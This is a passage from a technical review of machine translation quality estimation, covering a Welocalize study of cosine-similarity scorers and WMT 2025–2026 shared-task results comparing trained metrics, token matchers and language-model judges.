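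Welocalize recommends a light classifier on top of the cosine partly because training a dedicated model from scratch requires large-scale human annotation. Adapting an existing model requires much less. Rei and colleagues fine-tuned COMETKiwi with 500 rated translations for each of four new language pairs, and one version's Spearman correlation with human ratings on those pairs rose by 0.012 to 0.034. The gains are small, but the model already had correlations of 0.35 to 0.63 on these pairs before fine-tuning.

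### Labels, sampling error and the company's interest

People disagree about whether a translation is good enough, so some of the 10,000 judgments are probably wrong. The effect on the AUC can be worked out if the errors are random. Let a be the share of segments labelled acceptable that really are acceptable, and b the share of segments labelled unacceptable that really are acceptable. Then

measured AUC = 0.5 + (a − b) × (true AUC − 0.5)

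If 10 percent of the labels are wrong, a − b is about 0.79. A perfect scorer would then have a measured AUC of 0.89, and the cosine's measured 0.627 would correspond to a true AUC of 0.66. Random label errors therefore lower every scorer's measured AUC, but they cannot explain why the cosine did so much worse than the classifier on the same labels. An AUC of at least 0.751 is possible on these labels, so the data did not limit the two scorers to 0.63.

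The study gives no confidence intervals. With 3,000 test segments, the usual approximation gives a margin of error of about ±0.02 for an AUC near 0.63. The true uncertainty is somewhat larger because segments from the same document resemble each other. The 0.004 difference between COMET and the cosine is too small to show which is better, but the classifier's lead of 0.12 is clear for segments like these.

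The result also rests on one embedding model, one company's pipeline and one kind of content. Zaikis and colleagues expect saturation elsewhere too, because they think it follows from what a cosine measures. Similar saturation probably does occur with other encoders, but the degree may vary. LaBSE, which learned from translated sentence pairs, ranked errors in connectives far better than E5 did in the English–Greek test. A test of one encoder can't show that 0.63 is a ceiling for cosine similarity in general.

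Welocalize attributes the result to errors that barely affect embeddings, including omitted negations and wrong numbers. The data can't confirm this explanation, because the labels record only whether a segment was fit to publish, not which errors cosine similarity missed. In the Greek test, the bi-encoders did lower their scores for nearly all wrong numbers, although such a drop can be too small to stand out from the score differences between segments.

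The company sells quality estimation. *OPAL Enable* (Nunziatini, Karageorgos and colleagues, 2025) describes a Welocalize product in which a language model edits the machine translation, and a scorer then locks the segments that pass a threshold so that nobody reviews them. The paper puts the savings at about 35 percent of the cost of a human-only workflow. Karageorgos and Schliem worked on both this paper and the 2026 study. A company has little reason to exaggerate the failure of a scorer it had put into production, so the finding about the cosine is fairly credible. The gain from the classifier, however, favours the company, and it is the result that depends on the random split.

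The product description suggests another reason for the low AUC. If the 10,000 segments had already been through such an editing step, the obvious errors would have been removed before scoring, and the remaining ones would be harder for any method to find.

### Other companies' systems

Google researchers framed the problem in much the same way six years earlier. In *Practical Perspectives on Quality Estimation for Machine Translation*, Zhou, Chelba and Li (2020) argued that users of machine translation mainly want to know whether a sentence is adequate or needs editing. Models that predicted the amount of editing did poorly on this question. When the researchers replaced the output layer with one that gives a yes-or-no answer, the models found 50 to 60 percent of the adequate translations at 90 percent precision.

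This result looks far better than anything at Welocalize, but much of the difference comes from the quality of the translations being scored. Zhou and colleagues had in mind a system that gets 75 to 80 percent of its translations right. To reach a precision of 90 percent from there, a scorer has to raise the odds that an approved translation is good by a factor of 2.3 to 3. Starting from 41.1 percent, it has to raise them by a factor of 13. In the normal model, the Google result corresponds to an AUC between about 0.71 and 0.78, and the Welocalize classifier's 0.751 is in the middle of that range. Differences in translation quality can therefore make the same scorer useful to one company and nearly useless to another.

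*Automatic Translation for Software with Safe Velocity*, by Schmidtke and Groves, describes the workflow Microsoft used when it began to publish machine-translated text in its Office products without review. The workflow combines quality estimation with a profile of each piece of text, an assessment of how much an error would affect users, and customer feedback after release. Like the surface features at Welocalize, the profile helps to decide which texts are safe to translate automatically, regardless of the translation itself. The assessment of user impact adds information that cannot come from comparing two texts.

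Pangeanic, another translation company, reports a much lower error rate for its own system. Dhobale, Herranz Pérez and Albert Girona (2026), in *Multilingual Machine Translation Quality Estimation*, tested it on 6,006 wrong translations in 16 language pairs from *ACES*, a challenge set with 68 kinds of error. It approved 65 of them, or 1.1 percent. But they tested only wrong translations, so a system that rejected everything would have had an error rate of zero. *ACES* includes a correct translation for every item, so they could have measured how many of those the system rejects. They also claim that automatic editing repaired 67.6 percent of the wrong translations, but they counted a repair as successful when the same scorer approved it.

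No company appears to have published a comparison of cosine similarity with a cross-encoder on its own translations. The nearest substitute is a study of text from the web, *A Framework for Large-Scale Parallel Corpus Evaluation*. Chaplynskyi and Zakharov (2025) scored 55 million English–Ukrainian sentence pairs that could be used to train translation systems, and had linguistics students rate 9,775 of them from 0 to 100. The cosine between LaBSE embeddings had a correlation of 0.59 with the ratings, compared with 0.19 for bicleaner-ai, a transformer classifier made for filtering such data. Two large language models that read both sentences reached 0.73 and 0.76.

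They also combined six quality estimation models, including three versions of COMETKiwi, which explained 56 to 59 percent of the variation in the ratings. A correlation of 0.59 corresponds to about 35 percent, so the cosine was clearly behind the combined models, but it was much more useful than at Welocalize.

The kind of data probably explains this. Text from the web contains pairs that are not translations of each other, and the students flagged 5.7 percent of the sample as garbled. Chaplynskyi and Zakharov also drew the sample evenly from ten bands of estimated quality, so it contained many more very bad pairs than a translation company would see. Contrastive training prepares an encoder to separate translations from unrelated sentences. The ratings were noisy, with an agreement of 0.428 among the three most active raters, where 1 is perfect, and this probably lowered the correlations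 for every method.

*Model-Based Quality Assessment for Massively Multilingual Parallel Data* (Ibrahim, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same division of labour. It uses the cosine between multilingual embeddings only to decide whether two sentences are translations of each other at all, with a separate threshold for each language direction, and uses a quality estimation model to assess how good the translation is.

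## Shared tasks that rank automatic evaluators against human annotators

Every year, the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) compares dozens of automatic evaluators on the same public translations. Teams receive source texts and translations, submit a score for each translation, and learn afterwards how well their scores agree with human ratings. Most of the translations come from systems in WMT's translation contest, which range from small research models to commercial services.

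The 2025 evaluators include COMETKiwi (a cross-encoder), COMET (separate encoding with a trained head), the token matchers BERTScore and YiSi-1, and many large language models prompted to act as judges. The list does not include plain cosine similarity between a source vector and a translation vector, so the contest does not test the scorer that Welocalize used.

### Two measures

WMT tests evaluators both on comparing translation systems and on comparing translations of the same text, because an evaluator can be good at the first and poor at the second. This happens when its mistakes on single texts cancel out over hundreds of them.

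For systems it uses soft pairwise accuracy (SPA). For every pair of systems A and B, the organisers calculate one p-value from the human ratings and one from the evaluator's scores. A p-value near 0 means that the scores clearly favour A, a value near 1 means that they clearly favour B, and 0.5 means that they show no difference. The measure is

SPA = average over all pairs of systems of (1 − |p_human − p_evaluator|)

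If human annotators clearly prefer A, with a p-value of 0.01, an evaluator with a p-value of 0.06 scores 0.95 for this pair. One that finds no difference scores 0.51, and one that ranks B higher, with a p-value of 0.90, scores 0.11. An evaluator also scores close to 1 when both it and the annotators are uncertain.

For single translations, WMT used tie-calibrated accuracy in 2025. It compares every pair of translations of the same source and measures how often the evaluator and the annotator agree that the first is better, the second is better, or the two are equal. Most evaluators output decimals and would almost never declare a tie, so each evaluator gets its own threshold below which a difference in scores counts as a tie. If people rate three translations 90, 90 and 60 and an evaluator gives them 0.82, 0.80 and 0.70, it gets two of the three pairs right without a threshold and all three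 with a threshold of 0.03.

### Trained evaluators before 2025

WMT has compared evaluators since 2008, when the main ones counted words that a translation shared with a reference. Each year's contest also produced new human ratings, which researchers used to train evaluators. Google trained its MetricX family of evaluators on ratings that WMT collected between 2015 and 2023.

*FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that TransQuest and COMET-QE won the first WMT contests for reference-free evaluators, and that COMETKiwi won the 2022 quality estimation contest. That year, the organisers of the metrics contest found neural evaluators significantly better than non-neural ones across different kinds of text. Language-model judges arrived in 2023 with GEMBA and its variant GEMBA-MQM, which asks the model to list errors and their severity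 without using a reference.

### The 2025 results

The 2025 contest broke this pattern for single translations. Lavie and colleagues compared 48 evaluators on 16 language pairs, 14 of which had a human reference. The evaluators were 9 baselines, 27 team submissions, and 12 general-purpose language models that the organisers prompted. Around 20 translation systems took part in each language pair. The organisers chose source texts that a difficulty estimator had marked as hard to translate, and the segments were paragraphs rather than sentences.

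These are the averages over those fourteen pairs for some of the evaluators:

| Evaluator | Method | Uses a reference | Ranking systems (SPA) | Ranking single translations (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | language-model judge | no | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| TASER-Ref | judge using OpenAI's o3 | yes | 0.846 | 0.549 |
| Claude 4 | language-model judge | no | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | judge using GPT-4.1 mini | no | 0.811 | 0.533 |
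| YiSi-1 | token matching | yes | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | shared character sequences | yes | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BERTScore | token matching | yes | 0.770 | 0.553 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | trained on ratings | yes | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET-22 | trained on ratings | yes | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| MetricX-25-QE | trained on ratings | no | 0.681 | 0.524 |
| Sentinel-cand | sees only the translation | no | 0.572 | 0.494 |
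| COMETKiwi-22 | trained on ratings | no | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src | sees only the source | no | 0.509 | 0.193 |

GPT-4.1 and TASER-Ref ranked translation systems best. At ranking single translations, the three evaluators not trained on ratings (YiSi-1, chrF and BERTScore) took the top three places, ahead of MetricX and every version of COMET. The margins were narrow, and YiSi-1 agreed with the annotators on only about two more pairs per hundred than COMET-22 did.

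### Evaluators that see only one of the texts

Two of the baselines, called sentinels, each see only one of the two texts needed to judge fidelity. Sentinel-src predicts a translation's quality from the source alone, and Sentinel-cand predicts it from the translation alone. Both learned from ratings in earlier contests. If a sentinel does as well as ordinary evaluators, then an evaluator can score well on the test without comparing the two texts.

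Sentinel-src gives every translation of a source the same score, so it can only predict ties. Its accuracy of 19.3 percent should therefore be about the share of pairs that people rated equal. If so, guessing at random between "first better" and "second better" would be right about 40 percent of the time, compared with 55.8 percent for the best evaluator.

Sentinel-cand, which never sees the source, scored 49.4 percent, well above random guessing and slightly above COMETKiwi, a trained cross-encoder that reads the source with the translation. COMETKiwi had no advantage partly because WMT's ratings also reflect fluency, which a model can judge from the translation alone. A shared task can therefore rank a cross-encoder poorly even though the cross-encoder ranks most planted errors correctly.

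### Why language models ranked single translations badly

Claude 4 was among the best at ranking systems, but its accuracy on single translations was 35.2 percent, which is below random guessing. Ties are the most likely explanation. A language model asked for a score from 0 to 100 tends to repeat a few round numbers. If it gives 95 to two translations that people rated 90 and 80, the pair counts as an error, and the threshold cannot fix this because it can create ties but not break them. Over many texts, the better system still gets fewer low scores, so the model can still rank systems well.

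GEMBA-v2 fits this explanation. According to Kim and colleagues, it scores each text ten times and combines the results, which produces finer distinctions than a single round number. It reached 0.533 with GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 0.489 for the larger GPT-4.1, which scored each text once. The prompts also differed, so the averaging may not explain the whole difference.

Lavie and colleagues suggest that harder sources, longer segments, fewer segments per language pair, and a wider range of languages and translation quality are other possible causes of the unusual ranking. They also repeated the system ranking using ordinary pairwise accuracy, which ignores how certain a difference is. The results hardly changed, so the choice of SPA does not explain why chrF and its relatives did so well.

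### What the reference contributed

YiSi-1 and BERTScore use embeddings to match the tokens of a translation with those of a human reference translation in the same language. Their success is therefore not evidence that the cosine between the embeddings of a source and its translation measures fidelity. chrF uses no embeddings and did almost as well as YiSi-1, which suggests that the reference contributed more than the embeddings did.

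Evaluators that ran both with and without a reference translation scored higher with one. The reference raised MetricX-25 from 0.524 to 0.539 on single translations and TASER from 0.499 to 0.549.

The benefit of a reference depends on its quality. WMT's annotators also rated the references, without favouring them. In five language pairs the reference ranked above every system, but in English–Russian it ranked between 9th and 11th of 19, and in Czech–German between 9th and 12th of 21. Lavie and colleagues found that SPA was lower in the pairs with weak references than in those with strong ones, by 0.163 for YiSi-1, 0.152 for chrF and 0.148 for BERTScore, but by only 0.043 for COMET-22. Several language models that used no reference scored 0.11 to 0.20 higher on the pairs with weak references, so these pairs were not simply harder to judge.

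The English–Italian and English–Maasai pairs have no references, so they come closest to the task of judging a translation of a text that nobody has translated before. YiSi-1, BERTScore and chrF need a reference and cannot run on them. GEMBA-v2 ranked systems best on these pairs, with an SPA of 0.764, against 0.583 for MetricX-25 and 0.517 for COMETKiwi. Scores on single translations were closer, at 0.512 for GEMBA-v2, 0.514 for MetricX-25 and 0.485 for COMETKiwi, which again did not beat Sentinel-cand (0.492).

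### Translation systems tuned on the evaluators

Some developers build a translation system using the same evaluator that later scores it. The system may produce twenty candidate translations and submit the one with the highest COMET score, or its training may reward high COMET scores. If COMET does not penalise a certain kind of error, translations with that error are more likely to be selected or rewarded, and the system's COMET score rises by more than its quality. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) therefore warns that a ranking by automatic evaluators may favour systems that select their output this way.

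Lavie and colleagues measured the effect by recalculating SPA on a subset of systems that had probably not been tuned on any evaluator, mainly general-purpose language models and public translation services:

| Evaluator | SPA, all systems | SPA, untuned systems |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 |
| YiSi-1 | 0.791 | 0.789 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 0.770 |
| MetricX-25 | 0.711 | 0.756 |
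| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 0.526 | 0.551 |

Removing the tuned systems narrowed the gap between COMET-22 and YiSi-1 from 0.082 to 0.019, so tuning explains most of COMET-22's poor result at ranking systems. The organisers did not repeat the test for single translations, where YiSi-1's lead was more surprising. COMETKiwi gained little from the removal, so its low score has another cause, perhaps that the segments were paragraph-length while its training ratings were for single sentences.

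A company faces the same bias if its translation software chooses among candidate translations using a quality score and a checker then evaluates the chosen one with that same score. The second check adds almost no information. Lavie and colleagues advise developers not to evaluate a system with any evaluator that was used to train it.

### Very bad translations

Checkers also need to catch translations that fail completely. Lavie and colleagues defined these as translations that an annotator rated below 10 out of 100, and chose for each evaluator the cutoff that found them best. Because they chose the cutoffs on the test data, the results are somewhat optimistic. The table shows F1 scores in percent, with a second human annotator for comparison:

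| Evaluator | English–Egyptian Arabic | English–Bhojpuri | English–Serbian | English–Icelandic | English–Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 | 46 | 13 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 | 49 | 16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 | 54 | 15 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | 84 | 58 | 55 | 41 | 13 |
| YiSi-1 | 79 | 43 | 47 | 43 | 11 |
| Sentinel-src | 76 | 18 | 8 | 26 | 13 |

Many of the failed translations in the first three pairs were in the wrong language variety or script: standard Arabic instead of Egyptian, a mixture of languages instead of Bhojpuri, and Serbian in Latin instead of Cyrillic script. The second annotator recognised most of these failures, but the automatic evaluators missed many. COMETKiwi, which does not use a reference, was fourth best on average among all the evaluators, far above its place in the main ranking.

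The Arabic figures are less impressive than they look. Roughly 60 percent of the Arabic translations were in this category, so a checker that rejected every translation would also have an F1 of about 76. An F1 of 73 in Serbian is a strong result because only about 4 percent of the Serbian translations were in this category.

Annotators agreed little on Icelandic and Russian. Measured against the first annotator's ratings, the second annotator identified the worst Russian translations with an F1 of only 13, the same as a model that never saw a translation.

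The contest's challenge sets exposed further weaknesses. According to Lavie and colleagues, current evaluators can give high scores to fluent text unrelated to the source, are systematically biased by gender, behave erratically on very poor or unusual output, and correlate poorly with human judgments in languages with little training data. The first weakness matters most for fidelity. Sentinel-cand shows how it can arise, since an evaluator that mostly judges fluency will not detect that a fluent paragraph is about something else.

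### What changed in 2026

The 2026 contest reversed the result for single translations. It also used different languages, references and ratings, and changed one of the two measures.

WMT (2026) lists 21 language pairs, of which 11 are new and eight are priorities for teams. According to the WMT (2026) instructions for score prediction, annotators now use contrastive error span annotation, in which they see three translations of the same text side by side. The references, which people used to write from scratch, are now machine translations that people corrected or translations that software generated and selected.

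The new measure for single translations is Pairwise Difference Pearson (PDP), which DiIanni and Deutsch (2025) proposed. Like tie-calibrated accuracy, it compares translations of the same source, but it also takes the size of the differences into account. For each pair, it takes the difference between the two human scores, Δh, and the difference between the two evaluator scores, Δe, and computes the Pearson correlation between them. If every pair counts in both directions, the differences average zero and the formula becomes

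PDP = ΣΔhΔe / √(ΣΔh² × ΣΔe²)

Suppose people rate three translations 90, 85 and 20. Judge A scores them 95, 95 and 40, and judge B scores them 80, 70 and 69. B orders all three pairs correctly, while A ties the first two translations, so tie-calibrated accuracy is 3/3 for B and 2/3 for A. But the PDP is 0.998 for A and 0.62 for B, because A scores the very bad translation far below the other two, while B scores it only one point below the second. A is clearly the better judge for somebody who checks translations.

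DiIanni and Deutsch analyzed the 2024 data and found that PDP ranks sentinels properly and matches the weight people give to errors better than the accuracy measure does. It should also suit language-model judges, which produce many ties but react strongly to serious errors.

*Hy-MT3* (2026), a report by Tencent on its translation models, reproduces some of the official results for the eight priority pairs:

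| Evaluator | Uses a reference | Single translations (PDP) | Systems (SPA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | no | 0.736 | 0.924 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no | 0.735 | 0.920 |
| COMET-22 | yes | 0.610 | 0.862 |
| chrF | yes | 0.601 | 0.890 |
| xCOMET-XXL | yes | 0.540 | 0.822 |
| GEMBA-poly (Llama 3.3 70B) | no | 0.510 | 0.884 |
| BERTScore | yes | 0.496 | 0.858 |
| COMETKiwi-22 | no | 0.426 | 0.724 |

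The language models now lead on both measures, by a wide margin on single translations, although they work without a reference translation. The change of measure, stronger models and new data could each have contributed, and the published figures do not separate their effects. BERTScore fell 0.105 behind chrF on single translations, after the two were almost level in 2025.

Prompting a language model does not guarantee a good judge. GEMBA-poly, which uses the older Llama 3.3, did worse than chrF, a metric that counts shared characters. Strong judges also need not be large commercial models. The organisers' paper, listed in the programme that Machine Translate's *WMT26* reproduces, is subtitled "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators".

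COMETKiwi came last in the table. This is weak evidence about cross-encoders, since COMETKiwi dates from 2022 and had no reference, while COMET-22, which encodes each text separately, had one. The shared task therefore cannot replace the same-model comparisons that *TransQuest* made. The top of the table does show that a strong enough model that reads the source and translation together can beat every evaluator there that uses a reference.

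The corrected references may also have helped some evaluators. A reference made by correcting one system's output shares that system's wording, so chrF will tend to favour that system and others like it. Post-editors also leave acceptable phrasing alone, so good machine translations resemble the reference more than they would resemble a free human translation.

### Finding translations without errors

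In 2026 WMT added a task close to what translation companies do. Evaluators must classify each translation as error-free or not, instead of scoring it, so that error-free translations can be released without human review. The evaluators may not use a reference. WMT (2026) counts a translation as error-free if annotators gave it at least 85 points and marked no errors in it.

The measure is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which runs from −1 to 1. With TP and TN for correct approvals and correct rejections, and FP and FN for wrong approvals and wrong rejections, it is

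MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

Suppose 40 of 100 translations are error-free, and a checker approves 35, 25 of them correctly. That makes 25 true positives, 10 false positives, 15 false negatives and 50 true negatives, so the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), the measure WMT uses, is 1,100 / 2,337, or 0.47. A checker that rejects everything would be right 60 percent of the time, but its MCC would be 0, which is why the organisers include one as a baseline.

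This task requires choosing a cutoff as well as producing a good ranking. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, describe an entry that asks GPT-5.4 for a score, without asking it to list errors or reason first. They compared prompts by AUC on translations from earlier contests and kept only the ones that beat COMETKiwi and xCOMET. Two candidates had nearly the same AUC but differed in how sensitive they were to the cutoff. One had a slightly higher best MCC, but its MCC fell quickly on either side of the best cutoff, while the other's stayed nearly constant over a wide range of cutoffs.

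Garland and Berger preferred the plateau because nobody had contrastive ratings to develop on, and annotators who see three translations side by side may score differently from annotators who see one. A company also lacks matching ratings when it takes on a new client, language or kind of text. They tested on only two language pairs with human ratings. For Northern Sámi, which neither of them speaks, they made a test by inserting random errors into 1,000 of 2,000 segments. Such errors are much easier to detect than real mistranslations.

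### Language-model judges under closer inspection

A judge can lead a contest and still have faults that the contest does not measure. Several studies from 2026 looked for them.

*Hy-MT3* compared the consistency of its own judge, TransRubric, with that of ten professional annotators on 651 Chinese–English and English–Chinese translations. TransRubric checks a translation against a list of error types, grades each error and gives a score from 0 to 100. When it scored the same translation ten times, the scores had an average standard deviation of 3.3 points, compared with 15.6 for the ten annotators' scores. Repeated runs of one judge should agree more than ten different people do, so the comparison shows that TransRubric is stable but doesn't show that its scores are correct.

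Accuracy was harder to establish. The researchers took pairs of translations of the same source and checked how often TransRubric and ten human annotators preferred the same translation as a panel of experts. TransRubric agreed with the panel on 59.9 percent of the pairs and the annotators on 54.7 percent on average, though three annotators did better than TransRubric. The experts had reached their verdicts by revising the annotators' scores, which should have favoured the annotators. On the WMT26 data, TransRubric had a PDP of 0.744, which was 0.008 above Gemini 3.6 Flash, the model it runs on. But that gain is small, and Tencent both built TransRubric and tested it after the contest.

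*Large Language Models for Machine Translation Quality Annotation* (2026) reaches a similar but less optimistic conclusion. On some tasks, models agreed with people as much as people agreed with one another, but both levels of agreement were low and varied by language, text type and annotation scheme.

When a judge compares two translations directly, its preference can also depend on the order in which they appear. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a University of Amsterdam team that used such a judge to choose among candidate translations. When the team reversed the order of the same two translations, a weaker model often changed its preference. On Chinese, the measure of disagreement was 51.4 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 12.6 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. Letting the model reason before it answered made little difference. A checker that scores each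 translation separately avoids this problem but still needs a cutoff.

A judge may also prefer translations that stay close to the source. Kim and colleagues built an evaluator called FACET that prompts GPT-4.1 mini in three passes. One pass compares the source and translation for changes in meaning, one proofreads the translation without seeing the source, and one checks that names and terms stay the same throughout the document. On the WMT26 translations, machine output that people had corrected ranked 1.3 on average among all the systems, while translations that people wrote from scratch ranked 13.3.

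FACET may be giving low scores to free translations that are faithful, as COMETKiwi seemed to do with an official translation that added explanations. But the human translations could also be worse. In 2025, annotators placed the human references in the middle of the ranking for several language pairs. Kim and colleagues had no human ratings for the new data and left the question open.

A WMT score combines fidelity with fluency, style and following instructions, which weakens the shared task as a test of fidelity. FACET addresses this with separate passes. *FiRE* (2026) compares pairs of Chinese translations separately on fidelity, fluency, style and overall quality. Judges that list errors by type can make all four comparisons, but COMETKiwi and xCOMET are included only in the overall one, using a single score.

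The shared task also uses kinds of text that trained evaluators have already seen. Schmidt, Wahle and colleagues, in *Who Watches the Watchmen*, point out that developers build most evaluators on WMT data, and that earlier tests on new kinds of text also changed the annotators or the translation systems. They kept both fixed and collected 18,800 annotated error spans in three language pairs, covering news and two technical fields that the evaluators had not seen. They state the result in their subtitle, "Humans Disagree With Translation Metrics on Unseen Domains".

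### Scores that mean different things in different languages

WMT's measures compare translations only within one language pair, so an evaluator can do well even if the same score reflects different quality in different languages. Using a single cutoff may then let through bad translations in one language and exclude good ones in another, as with uncalibrated cosines.

Lavie and colleagues warn that trained evaluators tend to score translations lower because of the language they are in. Translations into languages with little data are usually worse, so an evaluator can learn to associate those languages with low scores. In *XQ-MEval*, Liu, Qu and colleagues (2026) built a dataset with translations of matching quality in several languages, so that any remaining difference in scores must come from the evaluator. They used it to align score distributions across languages, and report that this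 makes evaluation across languages fairer and more reliable.

RankedCOMET, an entry to the 2025 contest, replaced COMET-22's scores with ranks within each language pair. Its accuracy on single translations stayed at 0.539, because the order of the translations within a language had not changed, and its SPA rose only from 0.709 to 0.716. The contest's measures therefore capture little of the effect of this change, which could still matter a great deal to a company that applies one cutoff to 38 languages.

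Even within one language, a statistically significant difference between two systems' scores may be too small for annotators to confirm. Lavie and colleagues calculated how far apart two systems' average scores must be before there is an 80 percent chance that annotators will also find a significant difference. The required gap was 3.0 points for BLEU, 0.048 for COMETKiwi and 0.0078 for YiSi-1. Gaps of only 0.87 points, 0.0046 and 0.0013 were enough for statistical significance on the evaluator's own scores with the same confidence. COMETKiwi can therefore detect a difference about ten times smaller than one that people are likely to confirm. These figures apply to averages over whole test sets, not to single translations.

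### Asking questions, and generating a reference

Some evaluators test a translation by asking questions about it instead of scoring the two texts directly. A language model writes questions about the source, then answers them once from the source and once from the translation. A mismatch points to an error. For the Chinese sentence about designing a car for blind people, a question could be "Who is the car for?", and the translation "a car for blind driving" would lead to a different answer. The method does not depend on wording, and it shows a reviewer where the problem lies. But it catches only errors that a question covers, so it can miss a dropped "some" or a wrong tense, and questions drawn from the source alone will rarely reveal content that the translation added. It also needs a way to decide whether two answers mean the same thing, the problem Risch and colleagues' cross-encoder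 was meant to solve.

Another approach generates the missing reference. A strong translation system translates the source again, and the evaluator measures how similar the translation under review is to this new version. Both texts are then in the same language, so BERTScore, YiSi-1 or even chrF can compare them. However, the new version may contain errors, and if the same model produced both translations, they may share an error and match perfectly. The 2025 results for weak references suggest that a poor reference would affect token matchers most. WMT now relies on such references for some of its language pairs, and Machine Translate's programme for the 2026 conference includes a paper on how to build them, co-written by some of the shared task's organisers. A translation checker using this approach needs a second translation of every text, and a language model that can translate well enough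 to supply the reference can also judge the original translation directly.
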